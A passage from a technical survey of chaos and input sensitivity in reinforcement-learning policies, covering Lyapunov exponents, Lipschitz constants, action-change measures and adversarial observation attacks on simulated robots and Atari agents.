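Young and Pugeault applied the method to seven simulated tasks: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. They trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, which learn action values from stored experience, and with Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on episodes generated by that model. For comparison, they included a controller that does nothing.

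The do-nothing controller had a largest exponent of 0 in every task. SAC and TD3 were stable in the three point-mass and pole tasks, but Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic in each of them. In the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. In total, 15 of the 21 combinations of algorithm and task were chaotic.

In one demonstration, a SAC policy controlled the walker from starting positions that differed only in torso angle, by 0.0005 degrees either way. The policy and the simulator were both deterministic. The runs visibly diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably, although the policy performed well on average.

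The researchers also treated the sequence of rewards as a trajectory and estimated a separate exponent for it. This reward exponent was negative in the point-mass and pole tasks and positive in the walker and cheetah tasks. Dreamer V3's pole policies therefore produced chaotic motion but stable rewards. The cart and pole never settled into a single state, but they stayed within a region where the reward was high.

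### Training against divergence

To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. The learned model is stochastic, so it can predict different futures from the same starting state. The method generates three and penalises the policy for the variance between them. This variance is only a proxy for the Lyapunov exponent, because the model's uncertainty about the environment can also make the predictions differ.

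They then tested the policies with random noise on every observation. The table shows the exponents and noise-free rewards without and with the penalty, and how the penalty affected performance under noise. The maximum reward is 1,000.

| Task | Largest exponent | Reward | Performance under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 → −0.028 | 870 → 881 | Not reported |
| Pole balance | 0.025 → 0.023 | 979 → 971 | Better |
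| Pole swing-up | 0.015 → 0.024 | 781 → 866 | Better |
| Walker stand | 0.169 → 0.065 | 973 → 962 | Similar |
| Walker walk | 0.161 → 0.141 | 949 → 951 | Better |
| Walker run | 0.135 → 0.111 | 646 → 698 | Better |
| Cheetah run | 0.034 → 0.028 | 738 → 675 | Similar |

The penalty seems useful, but the results don't show that it works by reducing chaos. The standing walker had by far the largest drop in its exponent but performed no better under noise. In the swing-up task, the exponent rose, yet the policy performed better under noise. This may be because the exponent describes how a single tiny change grows, whereas the test added new, often large errors at every step. Penalising uncertain futures might also steer a policy towards states that are easier to control, whether or not the exponent falls.

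### Chaos, reward and safety

The standing walker also shows that a policy can perform well even when its motion is chaotic. Without the penalty, it had the highest exponent in the table and still scored 973 out of 1,000. It stayed upright, though its joints presumably moved in ways that nobody could predict for long.

Discounting helps explain when a chaotic trajectory affects the return. The gap between two trajectories grows like $e^{\lambda_1 t}$, while the weight on later rewards shrinks like $\gamma^t$. Wang and colleagues proved that if $\lambda_1$ is below $-\ln\gamma$, a small change in the starting state changes the return by at most a proportional amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold is about 0.01. Above the threshold, the guarantee is much weaker. When $\lambda_1$ is 0.05, for example, halving the worst-case change in return requires an initial gap about 30 times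 smaller.

Young and Pugeault describe the resulting graph of return against starting state as fractal, meaning that it stays jagged however closely one zooms in. Strictly, this applies only to episodes that never end. Wang and colleagues note that if the dynamics are smooth, the return over a finite horizon is also smooth, though it may be so steep that the difference hardly matters in practice. Crossing the threshold makes large changes in return possible but does not guarantee them. All seven of Dreamer V3's original policies were above it, yet the rewards on the pole tasks were stable.

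Averages can also be steady when individual trajectories are not. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, illustrate this with the logistic map, $s_{t+1} = m s_t(1 - s_t)$. For suitable values of $m$, two nearly equal starting values soon produce unrelated sequences, but in the long run both spend the same share of time in each part of the range. Similarly, two chaotic walkers might step in different places but fall equally often. The researchers prove that the distribution of returns changes gradually with the starting state if the distribution of next states also changes gradually enough, given the discount factor. That condition fails for a deterministic chaotic system, but they argue that noise in real systems usually makes it hold.

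The do-nothing controller is a weak baseline for the 2024 results. A walker with no power in its joints collapses and lies still, so small changes to it don't grow. The comparison shows that the policies introduced the chaos, but not whether any controller could perform the same task without it.

A follow-up by the same researchers largely answers this. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) ran each trained policy from 128 starting positions and picked the run with the highest reward. They then trained the policy further with a new reward for staying close to that run and keeping pace with it. For SAC on a walking humanoid, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003, while the task reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940. A gap of 0.0001 would reach 1 in about 48 steps at the old rate and about 2,700 at the new one, which is longer than the 1,000-step episode. The body and the task were the same,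 so the chaos was not necessary for walking.

The researchers blame rewards that leave part of the motion free. The humanoid's original reward depended only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so it gave no incentive for the limbs to return to a regular pattern. The new reward covers every observed quantity, and its success supports this explanation. But the method doesn't always help. When they applied it to a walking policy trained with PPO, the average exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053 and the reward fell from 961 to 904.

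A policy can have a low exponent and still perform badly. Before the extra training, PPO's humanoid walking policies had an exponent of only 0.012, but their reward was 28 out of 1,000. Afterwards, the exponent fell to 0.005 and the reward to 4.

### Unpredictability as an obstacle to assurance

Young and Pugeault argue that chaos is a problem even when the reward is high and stable. Real sensors measure the state only approximately, so nobody can predict a chaotic system's long-term behavior, and therefore nobody can guarantee that it will be safe. In *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, a doctoral thesis that develops both training methods, Young (2026) concludes that high-performing policies remain unsuitable for real-world use unless their predictability is guaranteed.

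A modest number of successful test runs is weak evidence that a policy is safe if the closed loop of policy and environment is chaotic. In a stable loop, runs that start close together converge, so one success is evidence about all the runs that start near it. Runs of a chaotic loop may end up in very different states even if their starting points differ by less than the sensors can detect. For the same reason, engineers would struggle to reproduce an accident from recorded data.

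A system can be chaotic and still be proven safe. An engineer doesn't need to predict where a robot's foot will land in ten minutes to show that the robot won't fall over. The proof only has to show that every state the system can reach is safe. Reachability analysis does this by calculating a region that contains all possible trajectories and checking that the whole region is safe. Chaos makes this harder because uncertainty about the state grows along with the gap between trajectories.

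### Mapping where trajectories separate

A single average exponent doesn't show where in the state space trajectories separate. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent does, because it measures the growth over a fixed number of steps $T$ from one particular start:

$$\sigma(s_0) = \frac{1}{T} \ln \lVert J(s_0) \rVert$$

Here $J(s_0)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the state after $T$ steps with respect to the starting state, and its norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a small change in the starting state. Calculating $\sigma$ for a grid of starting states gives a map whose ridges of high values mark where neighbouring trajectories diverge.

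*Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Krishna, Brunton and Song, 2023) presents such maps for simulated vehicles crossing a swirling flow. Some vehicles used learned policies, and others used model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The ridges divided the flow into regions, and the cost of reaching the goal was similar from all points within a region. Strong separation therefore also occurs without neural networks, and it may simply mark the line between two sensible routes.

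In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) built three measures of a policy from these maps and from where simulated runs end.

| Measure | Definition | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Boundary Repulsion | The average finite-time exponent over the safe cells next to obstacles | High values mean strong avoidance |
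| Aggregated Spurious Attractor Strength | The combined density of final positions at significant peaks away from the goal, divided by the peak density at the goal | Above 1, the other places outweigh the goal |
| Temporally-Aware Spurious Attractor Strength | The same ratio, with each peak weighted by the share of new runs from it that never reach the goal | Above 0, at least one peak is a real trap |

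The third measure improves on the second. In a grid world with a U-shaped trap, the second measure was 1.23 after training, which suggests a serious problem. The third was only 0.07, because nearly all the runs that restarted from those peaks reached the goal.

Mean Boundary Repulsion is harder to defend. Under this measure, rapid separation of trajectories near an obstacle is a sign of safety, while Young and Pugeault treat rapid separation as a danger. Both interpretations can be right, because trajectories may separate when they pass an obstacle on different sides or when one passes and the other crashes, and the exponent doesn't distinguish these cases. In a grid world with scattered blocks, the untrained policy scored 0.085 and the fully trained one 0.081, even though only the trained policy reliably headed for the goal.

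Nasir and Zenati also derive a certificate. If the exponent is at most $\sigma_{\max}$ throughout a convex region, two starts within $\delta$ of each other end up within $\epsilon$ after $T$ steps, provided that

$$\delta < \epsilon\, e^{-\sigma_{\max} T}$$

For a policy that balances a pendulum, the maximum exponent over 20 steps was 0.716. To guarantee a final gap below 0.05, the initial gap must then be below about 0.00000003, far smaller than any practical sensor error. The policy seems much less sensitive than this bound implies, because all the simulated trajectories converged on the upright position. The certificate takes its maximum from a grid of sampled states, so it is a proof only if the exponent is no higher between the grid points.

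The tests covered only three two-dimensional grid worlds and three standard control tasks, the most complex of which was a lunar lander with eight state variables. The researchers varied only the lander's position and set the other six variables to zero. Both attractor measures were 3.9, and the researchers judged the policy unsafe. This result justifies investigating the policy further, but states in which the lander is motionless and level are only a small part of what the policy would meet in use. Mapping the whole state space soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 starting states, and the 18-variable walker would need $10^{36}$.

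## Measuring how far the action moves

Researchers often measure sensitivity one decision at a time, rather than over whole trajectories, by comparing the policy's output for the true observation $s$ with its output for an altered observation $\tilde{s}$. Some of these measures require only running the policy on chosen inputs and recording the outputs, while others need the network's gradients or weights.

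| Measure | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of switched actions | Share of states where the top-scoring action differs between $s$ and $\tilde{s}$ | Queries to test a given change, gradients to search for a bad one |
| Distance between continuous actions | $\lVert \pi(\tilde{s}) - \pi(s) \rVert_2$ | The same |
| Total variation distance | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \lvert \pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \rvert$ | The same, if queries return action probabilities |
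| KL divergence | $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \dfrac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid \tilde{s})}$ | The same as for total variation |
| Smallest switching change | Smallest $\lVert \tilde{s} - s \rVert$ that changes the top-scoring action | Gradients for an estimate, weights for a guarantee |
| Lipschitz constant | Largest $\lVert \pi(s) - \pi(s') \rVert / \lVert s - s' \rVert$ over a region | Queries or gradients for a lower bound, weights for an upper bound |

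### Switched actions and action distances

Researchers measure the rate of switched actions by running an episode, altering the observation at each step and counting how often the preferred action changes. The rate depends heavily on which alterations they try, since random noise usually switches far fewer actions than worst-case changes do. A gradient search finds more of the changes that switch the action, but it can still miss some, so the rate it gives is a lower bound on the worst-case rate.

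Zhang and colleagues also measured the action certification rate, the share of steps at which they could prove that no allowed change to the input switches the action. One of their Pong policies kept its perfect score of 21 under a ten-step gradient attack, yet its certification rate was zero. A rate of zero means only that the method failed to find such a proof for any step. The true share of switchable actions could be anywhere between the estimates from attacks and from certification.

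For continuous actions, the equivalent is the largest distance $\lVert \pi(\tilde{s}) - \pi(s) \rVert_2$ over the perturbation ball. The search can't start at the true observation, because the distance is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues get around this by adding random noise to the gradient steps. For policies that draw actions from a normal distribution, they also divide each component of the action change by the policy's standard deviation in that component.

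The largest action change isn't always the most harmful. Zhang and colleagues compared the search for the largest change with an attack that learns to estimate action values, then looks for observations that lead to low-value actions. The table gives average rewards for ordinary PPO policies on three simulated walking and hopping robots.

| Robot | No attack | Largest action change | Lowest estimated value |
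|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

The attack on Walker2d's actions reduced its reward by only 3%, while the attack on value reduced it by 80% with the same perturbation budget. The walker probably tolerates large action changes in some directions but not in others. The attack on actions may instead have missed the largest action change, but this is less likely because the same attack greatly reduced the humanoid's reward.

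### Changes in action probabilities

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. In the earlier braking example with softmax, the probability of braking fell from 62.2% to 47.5%, so the distance is 0.147. If the policy had always taken the top-scoring action, the same input change would have given a distance of 1.

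Total variation is hard to compute for most continuous distributions, so researchers often use the KL divergence instead. It gives an upper bound through Pinsker's inequality:

$$D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$$

In the braking example, the KL divergence is 0.0438 and the resulting bound on total variation is 0.148, which is almost exact. A large KL divergence is less informative because it has no upper limit, while total variation can't exceed 1. For two normal distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta\mu$, the KL divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$.

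Both measures make a policy look less sensitive if it acts more randomly. If a normally distributed action has standard deviation $\sigma$ and its mean shifts by a small amount $d$, the total variation distance is about $0.4\,d/\sigma$. (Zhang and colleagues give the factor as 0.8, which is twice the correct value under the definition used here.) Doubling $\sigma$ therefore halves the distance, even though the mean moves just as far. If engineers deploy the policy without its randomness, any shift in a continuous action gives a total variation distance of 1. The plain distance between actions is more useful in that case.

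### From action change to lost value

The bound on lost return that Zhang and colleagues proved depends on the total variation distance. If $V_\pi(s)$ is the value of state $s$ with accurate observations and $\tilde{V}(s)$, as before, is its value under the strongest adversary, then

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big)$$

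$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max \lvert R \rvert$$

The constant $\alpha$ is very large for typical discount factors. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then $\alpha = 2(1 + 0.99/0.0001) = 19{,}802$. But the return always lies between −100 and 100, so no adversary can reduce it by more than 200. The theorem is therefore uninformative once the distance exceeds $200/19{,}802$, or about 0.01.

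Few policies are likely to stay under that limit. For a normally distributed action, the mean can shift by only about 2.5% of a standard deviation. A policy that always takes the top-scoring action has a distance of either 0 or 1 in each state, and the theorem uses the largest distance across all states. The bound is therefore useless if the input change can switch the action in even one state, even if the switch is harmless.

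The constant is large because a small change in action probabilities can cause a large loss in return. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays on a ledge and −1 for each step after it falls, with no way back. With accurate observations, it never steps off, so its expected return is 100. If an adversary can give it a 1% chance of stepping off at every step, the total variation distance is only 0.01, but the expected return drops to about −0.5, which is about half of the largest possible loss.

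This example also shows that the published constant is slightly too small. When the chance of stepping off is tiny, the loss approaches 20,000 times the distance, about 1% more than the theorem allows. The error hardly matters in practice, but it affects comparisons with later bounds.

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived a bound that depends on how much the states differ in value. If $\Delta V$ is the gap between the best and worst states' values without an adversary, the lost return is at most

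$$\left[\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Delta V + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\max \lvert R \rvert\right] \max_s D_{TV}$$

With the same discount factor and rewards, the bracket is $99\,\Delta V + 200$. If $\Delta V$ is 10, the bracket is 1,190 and the bound is informative up to a distance of about 0.17. A small $\Delta V$ tightens the bound because a wrong action can't do much lasting harm if no state is much worse than any other. In the ledge example, $\Delta V$ is 200 and the bracket is 20,000. The bound therefore improves least in tasks with irreversible failures, where an improvement would be most useful. Ying and colleagues also point out that $\Delta V$ is hard to estimate because it depends on the most extreme states.

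*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the theorem that uses KL divergence. This version is easier to compute, but it is never tighter than the original because it follows from Pinsker's inequality. These theorems give a good reason to reduce action changes during training, but they are too weak to show that a typical policy is safe.

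### The smallest change that switches the action

One can also look for the smallest input change that switches the action, rather than fixing a perturbation budget and checking for a switch. Nie and colleagues call the size of this change the robust radius. It is easy to interpret because engineers can compare it directly with a sensor's tolerance. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, the score gap was 0.5 and the weights' absolute values added up to 10, so the radius in the max norm is $0.5/10 = 0.05$.

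A deep network has no such simple formula. The DeepFool attack approximates the network as linear, moves the input to the nearest point where the action would switch under that approximation, and repeats until the network's action switches. The size of the total change is an upper limit on the radius, since a smaller change might also switch the action.

A lower limit on the radius requires a guarantee about the whole network. If no score can change by more than $L$ times the largest change in any input, then a change of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the best score and raise the runner-up by at most $L\varepsilon$ each. The radius is therefore at least the score gap divided by $2L$. Nie and colleagues use a network design for which $L = 1$, so the limit is half the gap. This limit may be far below the true radius if the scores tend to rise and fall together, because the gap then changes less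 than either score.

A small radius may be harmless, as in the earlier pillar example. A large radius can also mislead, because it covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm. Korkmaz's *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested changes that need no knowledge of the policy, such as blurring, rotation and altered brightness, on Atari games. These changes hurt performance more than optimised attacks did, even though they left the images closer to the originals by a measure of perceptual similarity. A slight rotation can change individual pixels a lot, so it may lie far outside a small max-norm ball.

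### Estimating Lipschitz constants

The measures so far depend on a particular input change or budget, but a Lipschitz constant covers changes of every size within a region. The local constant at a point is the limit of the ratio of output change to input change as the input change shrinks to zero. For a differentiable policy, it equals the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The global constant is the largest local constant over all inputs.

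A policy that always takes the top-scoring discrete action has no finite global Lipschitz constant, because its action jumps at the boundary between two choices. Researchers therefore measure how much its scores or its action probabilities change, and these two measurements can differ a lot. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax changes the probabilities by at most $\lambda/2$ times the change in the scores, where a larger $\lambda$ makes the policy favour the top-scoring action more strongly.

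Sampling gives a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant. The constant is at least as large as the ratio of output change to input change for any pair of inputs, but the sample may miss the worst pair. Nair tested softmax on the scores of randomly initialised policies, using about 25,000 states from each of two simple tasks. With $\lambda = 4$, the true constant is 2. The estimate for CartPole, which has two actions, reached 1.9996.

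That is an unusually easy case, since only two scores can change. Sampling is much less reliable with many inputs. In the 100-input example, the score gap has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1, and a step along the weights reaches it. A random direction typically gives a ratio of about 0.1, and the best of 25,000 random directions would probably give only about 0.4. Following gradients gets much closer to the constant, but it can't rule out a steeper spot elsewhere.

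Multiplying the norms of the layers gives an upper bound, because each layer stretches a change by at most its own norm. This bound is quick to compute but often very loose. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and its second layer multiplies the results by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100, but the second layer undoes the first, so the true constant is 1. It is still 1 with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, between the layers. If the network has three such pairs of layers in a row, the product is a million and the true constant is still 1.

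The difference matters when the constant is used in another calculation. For example, the growth bound for a closed loop is multiplied at every step by a factor containing the policy's Lipschitz constant. A sampled estimate may make that bound invalid, while a product of layer norms may make it too large to be useful.

### Units and realistic inputs

A Lipschitz constant also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a robot's turning speed changes by 2 for each metre of error in a distance reading and by 1 for each radian of error in an angle. The Lipschitz constant, using Euclidean distance between inputs, is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.24$. If an engineer records the distance in centimetres and divides the weights on that input by 100, the robot behaves exactly as before, but the constant falls to about 1.00, which makes the distance sensor seem almost irrelevant.

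Researchers often divide each input by its standard deviation in the training data, which makes the constant independent of the inputs' units. One unit then represents the input's normal variation, which may have little to do with the sensor's accuracy. For questions about sensor error, dividing each input by its sensor's tolerance is better. The constant then limits how far the action can move per unit of error, where one unit equals the sensor's tolerance.

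Another problem is that many of the inputs in a mathematical region could never occur. A camera image with independent noise on every pixel, for instance, may not match any possible scene. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) avoided such inputs in *Much Ado About Noising*, a study of simulated robot arms. Their policies learned by imitation rather than by reinforcement learning, but the method would work for either. They picked the 100 states in which the right action was most ambiguous. From each state, they simulated one step 64 times, each time adding random noise to the expert's action, and gave the policy the resulting observations. Every observation therefore came from a state the robot could physically reach.

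They used this to test a popular explanation for the success of flow policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise. The explanation is that these policies can react more sharply to their inputs, so they should have larger Lipschitz constants than policies that predict the action directly. Flow policies' estimated constants were lower on average in every task, at 1.41 against 1.71 for hanging up a tool and 12.4 against 14.1 for a set of kitchen tasks. The estimates varied too much to show that flow policies are less sensitive, but they are good evidence against the explanation.

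Pan and colleagues divided the change in the policy's action by the noise added to the previous action, not by the change in the observation, so these numbers aren't quite Lipschitz constants of the policy. The kitchen figures may be high partly because the noise changed the observations more in that task. The method is also less suitable for studying faulty or compromised sensors, which can produce readings that match no physical state.

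### Sensitivity that depends on direction

A single number also hides the direction in which the action moves. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, show why this matters for a humanoid robot. Their policy sends a target position for each joint to a conventional controller, which pulls the joint towards the target like a spring. If something pushes the joint, the policy may react by moving the target, which changes how stiff the joint feels. The effective stiffness is

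$$K_{eq} = K_p(I - \alpha J)$$

where $K_p$ is the controller's own stiffness, $J$ holds the derivatives of the policy's outputs with respect to the joint positions, and $\alpha$ here is a fixed scale for the actions, set to 0.25.

For a single joint with $K_p = 100$, a policy that doesn't respond to the push has $J = 0$, and the stiffness is 100. If $J$ is 2, the target moves with the push and the stiffness falls to 50. If $J$ is −2, the target moves against the push and the stiffness rises to 150. The last two policies have the same Lipschitz constant, even though the second makes the joint three times as stiff. A low constant doesn't guarantee a compliant robot either, since the joint is stiffer when $J$ is 0 than when $J$ is 2.

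He and Nakamura therefore replace the single limit $\lVert J \rVert \le K$ with a direction-dependent Lipschitz bound, the matrix condition $JJ^\top \preceq KK^\top$, which allows the action to be more sensitive in some directions than in others. They then apply the same idea to the effective stiffness instead of to $J$ alone. When a simulated Unitree G1 robot stepped on the spot, the policy they trained this way stayed within its stiffness limits in all the sampled directions, while policies with a single limit or no limit regularly exceeded them.

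This is good evidence that the direction-dependent measure captures something a single constant misses. It isn't a guarantee, because training penalised violations without ruling them out, and the check covered only sampled directions. The measure also covers only the joint positions, so it doesn't show how the policy would respond to a wrong velocity reading.

### Finding the sensitive directions

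For policies that observe images, researchers may want to know which parts of the input cause the sensitivity. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method for Atari policies. The earlier transfer tests by Korkmaz reused an attack on one frame, while this method combines information from every frame of several episodes:

1. In each state $s_i$, convert the action values to probabilities with softmax and compute the gradient $g_i$ of $-\ln \pi(a^* \mid s)$ at $s_i$, where $a^*$ is the preferred action there. This is the direction in which the policy's preference for $a^*$ weakens fastest.
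2. Average the products of these gradients into a matrix, $\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$.
3. Find the eigenvector of $\mathcal{L}$ with the largest eigenvalue. This principal direction, $G$, is the single pattern that best matches the gradients across all the states.

The principal direction has one value per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image of where the policy is most sensitive. In Pong, it highlighted the area where the player's paddle moves.

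To compare two sets of states, Korkmaz measures how well the principal direction $G'$ of one set fits the gradients of the other:

$$\Lambda = \frac{G'^\top \mathcal{L}\, G'}{G^\top \mathcal{L}\, G}$$

This ratio is 1 if $G'$ fits as well as the set's own principal direction $G$, and 0 if $G'$ doesn't fit at all. The table compares an ordinary run with a second ordinary run and with runs with altered observations.

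| Game | Second ordinary run | Carlini–Wagner attack | Image compression | Blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Blurring greatly changed the sensitive direction in all four games. Testing sensitivity on clean images may therefore miss the directions that matter when a camera is out of focus. But part of this change may be indirect, because blurred observations also change the policy's actions, which lead it to different states.

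The Pong results need particular caution because even two ordinary runs gave a ratio of only 0.49. This may be because several directions are about equally important, so small differences between runs determine which ranks first. Reporting the next few eigenvectors would show whether this is the case.

Korkmaz also applied the method to policies trained to resist attacks. These policies still had sensitive directions, but they were concentrated in small, separate patches of the image. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their gradients varied in size from state to state much more than those of ordinary policies. An average over an episode could hide the highest values, so evaluations should also report those values and the states in which they occur.

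## Measuring what the change costs the task

A change in action may ruin an episode or do no harm, whatever its size, so researchers also measure the effect on the task directly. They run the policy in its environment, alter its observations, and record the return, the success rate or the share of episodes in which the policy breaks a safety rule. This tests the whole closed loop, including the policy's own corrections, but the result depends heavily on which input changes the researchers try.

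### Setting up the test

A perturbation budget can be too small to make any policy fail, or so large that the observations no longer contain enough information for any policy to do the task. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that overly strong attacks can also make a task effectively unsolvable during training. Testing several budgets avoids relying on a single arbitrary one.

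Researchers also have to decide when to alter the observations and whether the tester can use the network's gradients or only see its actions. Altering every observation is the hardest test, but a real fault may affect only a few frames.

Comparing an attack with random noise shows whether the policy is fragile in general or only against particular patterns. If the return falls by 40% under an attack that searches for harmful changes and by 38% under noise, ordinary sensor error is already a problem. If noise lowers the return by only 2%, the danger comes mainly from rare combinations of errors. The noise should be the same size as the attack. Under a max-norm budget, an attack often changes every input by the full $\varepsilon$, while noise drawn uniformly from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ typically has only 0.58 times the Euclidean size. Changing each input by exactly $\varepsilon$,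 up or down at random, is a fairer baseline.

### An upper limit on the worst case

Let $J(\pi, \nu)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when an adversary $\nu$ alters its observations. The worst case is the minimum over all allowed adversaries, so any one of them gives only an upper limit:

$$\min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu) \le J(\pi, \nu_{\text{tested}})$$

If an attack leaves a policy with 900 points out of 1,000, the worst-case score is at most 900 but could be zero. A weak attack therefore makes a policy look more robust than it is.

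Many attacks are weak because they treat each step separately, looking for the change that most disturbs the current decision. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail in a small grid world where the best and worst routes cross the same square and leave it in the same direction. At that square, an attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action also pushes it off the worst route, so an attack that planned ahead would leave the action unchanged.

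For a fixed policy, the adversary's problem is itself an MDP, in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore train an adversary to plan over a whole episode. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* dates this idea to 2021. Qiaoben and colleagues compared such a learned adversary with their own two-stage attack, which first learns to do the task as badly as possible and then tries to make the tested policy behave that way. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for PPO policies, with the same budget across each row.

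| Robot | No change | Random noise | Largest action change at each step | Learned adversary | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,290 | 2,850 | 1,869 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 4,491 | 4,275 | 902 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,102 | 5,336 | 1,799 | −658 | −315 |
| Ant | 5,861 | 5,528 | 1,648 | −493 | −841 |

On every robot, at least one of the two long-term attacks did more damage than the step-by-step attack, but neither was always the stronger. Two attacks can produce similar results even when much greater damage is possible. On Walker2d, the step-by-step attack and the learned adversary both left the policy with a return of about 900 points, while the two-stage attack reduced it to below zero.

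The strength of a learned adversary also depends on its training settings. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the settings that produce the strongest adversary against one policy are often ineffective against another. A policy can therefore seem robust only because nobody tuned the adversary to it. Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with the 30 to 200 that earlier work typically used.

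Trying more attackers lowers the upper limit, but choosing the lowest of their measured averages also biases it downward. If all 2,328 attackers were equally strong, the lowest average would still typically fall about 3.5 standard errors below the true value by chance. Running the strongest attackers again on new episodes removes this bias.

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for attacks and included such a confirmation step. It targeted world-model agents such as Dreamer V3. The search raised the normalised drop in reward from 0.497 to 1.034 on 26 Atari games and from 0.319 to 0.682 on 20 control tasks. This is good evidence that weaker tests had overestimated these agents' robustness. However, the search could also vary the perturbation budget, so some of the extra damage may come from larger changes rather than better-chosen ones. The search also favoured attacks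 with consistent results, so it could pass over attacks that rarely work but do severe damage when they do.

### Which mistakes are expensive

A count of switched actions treats every switch alike. In Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way is harmless while the ball is far away, but it can lose the point when the ball is close. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, capture this difference with true criticality, the expected return a policy loses if it takes $n$ random actions in a row from step $t$ and then resumes control:

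$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

Here $R_\gamma$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with the random actions inserted. To estimate the loss, the researchers save the game at step $t$ and let the policy play on normally. They then reload the game at least ten times, insert different random actions each time, and average the results. With a discount factor of 0.99, they need to play only 459 steps ahead, because all later rewards together carry about 1% of the weight.

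The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which the expected loss stays within a chosen tolerance. Suppose the expected loss is 0.1 points for one random action, 0.4 for two and 1.2 for three. With a tolerance of 0.5, the margin is two actions. The margin is easier to interpret than a switching rate because it measures how dangerous a moment is by the number of mistakes the policy can make within the tolerance.

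Replaying the future is too slow during operation, so Grushin and colleagues estimate the margin from the gap between the network's scores for its best and worst actions, which is quick to compute. They used data from 1,000 episodes to link this gap to a margin that should hold 95% of the time. On data they had set aside, the underlying limits on lost return held at least 93% of the time for every combination of game, training algorithm and number of random actions.

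In Beamrider, a shooting game, a policy trained with the A3C algorithm had an average margin of 9.2 actions at a tolerance of 1, but the average was 2.5 one step before the policy lost its ship. Of these final moments, 47% had margins in the smallest 5%, compared with 22% for a policy trained with another algorithm, APE-X. The researchers suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the losses. That seems optimistic for a human supervisor, who would have a fraction of a second to notice the warning and find a better action.

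True criticality also averages over random actions, so it can understate the worst-case loss. If one of ten actions loses 100 points and the others lose nothing, a single random action loses 10 points on average, but an adversary who can trigger the bad action makes the policy lose all 100. And if the policy is already about to make a fatal mistake, a random action might save it, so true criticality is low when help is most needed. The quick signal can still give a warning in such cases, as it did in Beamrider.

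### A benchmark for world-model agents

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four variants of Dreamer in *ARB4WM*, all reinforcement learning agents that act on camera images. The benchmark has ten robot-arm tasks and ten other control tasks, and each result is an average over 20 runs. Five attacks target different parts of the agent, such as its action probabilities, value estimates or memory of past observations.

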